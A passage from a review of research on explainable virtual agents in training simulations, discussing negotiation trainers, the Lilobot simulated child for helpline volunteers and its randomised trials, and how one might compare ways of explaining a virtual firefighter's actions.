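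The study tested explanations during a task, when reading them takes time away from the task itself. In an after-action review, trainees have time to read and have already seen how the exercise ended. The study therefore doesn't show whether explanations would be useful in a review, even though they had no effect on speed in the game and participants wanted information.

### Understanding an opponent in a negotiation

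The Dutch group also tested its explanations in negotiation training. Participants reported that the virtual negotiator's explanations helped them understand the motives behind its behaviour. Understanding motives matters more in a negotiation than in the blocks game, because opponents often have good reason to hide what they want.

This finding concerns whether participants felt they understood, and they could be mistaken. The group had built a virtual negotiator with two alternative goal hierarchies, which produced the same behaviour but different explanations. Participants might feel they understood the negotiator better after hearing either explanation. Researchers could test whether they actually did by pausing the negotiation and asking which of several offers the negotiator would accept. Participants who understood its motives should do better than those who had only watched it bargain.

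*Simulated thoughts in virtual reality for negotiation training enhance self-efficacy and knowledge* describes another Dutch training system, which did aim to improve people's knowledge of negotiation. Trainees negotiate with virtual characters while a personalised voice-over presents a stream of simulated thoughts. According to the title, the training increased knowledge and self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own ability.

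However, the thoughts are about the trainee's own progress, not the opponent's reasons. The result supports giving trainees a commentary while they practise, but it cannot show that they learn from hearing why a character refused an offer. A thought such as "I should find out more before I make an offer" gives the trainee a strategy, whereas an opponent's explanation would let the trainee discover what they had misjudged.

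### Training volunteers for a children's helpline

Research on Lilobot, a simulated child who contacts a helpline about being bullied, provides far better evidence about learning. De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch children's helpline, handled about 900 conversations a day in 2024 and trained 300 new volunteers that year. Volunteers traditionally practise through role-play, which takes a lot of time and depends on available trainers. Al Owayyed wanted a simulation that could show trainees what the child says and why the child's behaviour changes.

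He first examined 43 systems that teach social skills through simulated characters. From these he derived a general design that separates the simulation of a social situation from the educational parts that guide the trainee. The child's beliefs belong to the simulation, while a message that tells the trainee about them belongs to the guidance. Researchers studying explanation can therefore leave the child unchanged and vary only what trainees learn about it afterwards.

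#### The randomised trial

Al Owayyed's trial had 346 participants, more than twenty times as many as the teamwork study. It randomly assigned them to forms of training that successively added practice with the simulated child, feedback and a structured self-reflection exercise. The measures included trainees' knowledge, performance and experience, and how useful they found the training.

Practice with the simulated child improved learning outcomes. Feedback added considerably to knowledge and performance. Adding reflection improved the trainees' reflective writing, but their performance improved less than with simulation and feedback alone.

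The trial gives good reason to combine a simulated character with feedback. It doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the character's reasons, because the groups differed in whether they received feedback at all. Feedback might point out a missed opportunity to ask about the child's feelings, remind the trainee how a good conversation is structured, or report that the child had stopped trusting the trainee. Only the last explains the child's behaviour, so a gain from feedback as a whole can't be attributed to the explanation.

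An experiment could isolate the effect of explanations by giving all trainees the same practice and advice on technique, and telling only half of them which of the simulated child's beliefs had changed and why. Suppose a trainee proposed a solution too early and the child became guarded. Trainees in both groups would be told that they should have explored the problem first, but only one group would also be told that the child had stopped believing they wanted to listen. Researchers could then compare how the two groups dealt with a different child.

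In the helpline trial, structured reflection made people better at writing about their practice but somewhat reduced how much their practice improved. This is relevant to the after-action review, which also relies on trainees thinking about what they did. The finding may not carry over, because an after-action review is a discussion, often with an instructor. It still shows that researchers should measure what trainees do after a review as well as how well they talk about what they did.

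#### Feedback about the child's values

The experiment with 193 participants came closer to testing explanations. One group talked to a child without explicit values, another to a child with values, and the third to a child with values, with feedback that described the child's state in terms of those values. Al Owayyed reports better outcomes when the child had values, especially in combination with this feedback.

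The first and third groups differed in both the child's model and the feedback, so comparing them cannot show what the feedback achieved. Only the feedback differed between the second and third groups. The child seemed slightly more believable to the group without feedback, but the difference was not reliable. A later test could compare the same two versions on a question with a right answer, such as how the child would react if the trainee suggested telling a teacher.

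Al Owayyed suggests further research on the transfer of knowledge. Doing well with a simulated child doesn't show that a volunteer will do well with a real one, whose beliefs no program can report.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare shared-model explanations directly with reconstructed ones. The teamwork study compared an explaining agent with one that gave no reasons. The preference studies compared different beliefs and goals from the same model. Neither can show whether trainees benefit when an explanation comes from the beliefs and goals that produced the action.

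Such an experiment would have to concentrate on actions that the two methods explain differently. Trainees see only the explanation, not the method behind it, so the choice of method can't affect their response when the explanations are identical. However, the selection of actions could determine which method does better in the experiment.

For example, the firefighter uses foam because there is no water. If his memory represents the lack of water only by having no entry for it, a replay can miss this reason, but an explanation based on the goal hierarchy can include it. Trainees who heard the shared-model explanation should be better at saying what he would have done with a working hydrant.

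In the basement search, reconstruction could help trainees more than a shared-model explanation. Suppose the firefighter has an order to search and also believes that a victim is there, and his program checks for orders first. The shared-model explanation is that he went because of the order. That is correct, but a trainee would probably infer that he would have stayed upstairs without the order, when he would still have gone down for the victim. A replay that deletes pairs of attributes would show that either reason was enough, and a trainee who knew that would predict his behaviour correctly.

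Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance what they want trainees to understand, because each kind of explanation helps with a different question. The record of the rule the firefighter followed helps trainees say what he was responding to, while a test of the alternatives helps them predict what he would do under different orders.
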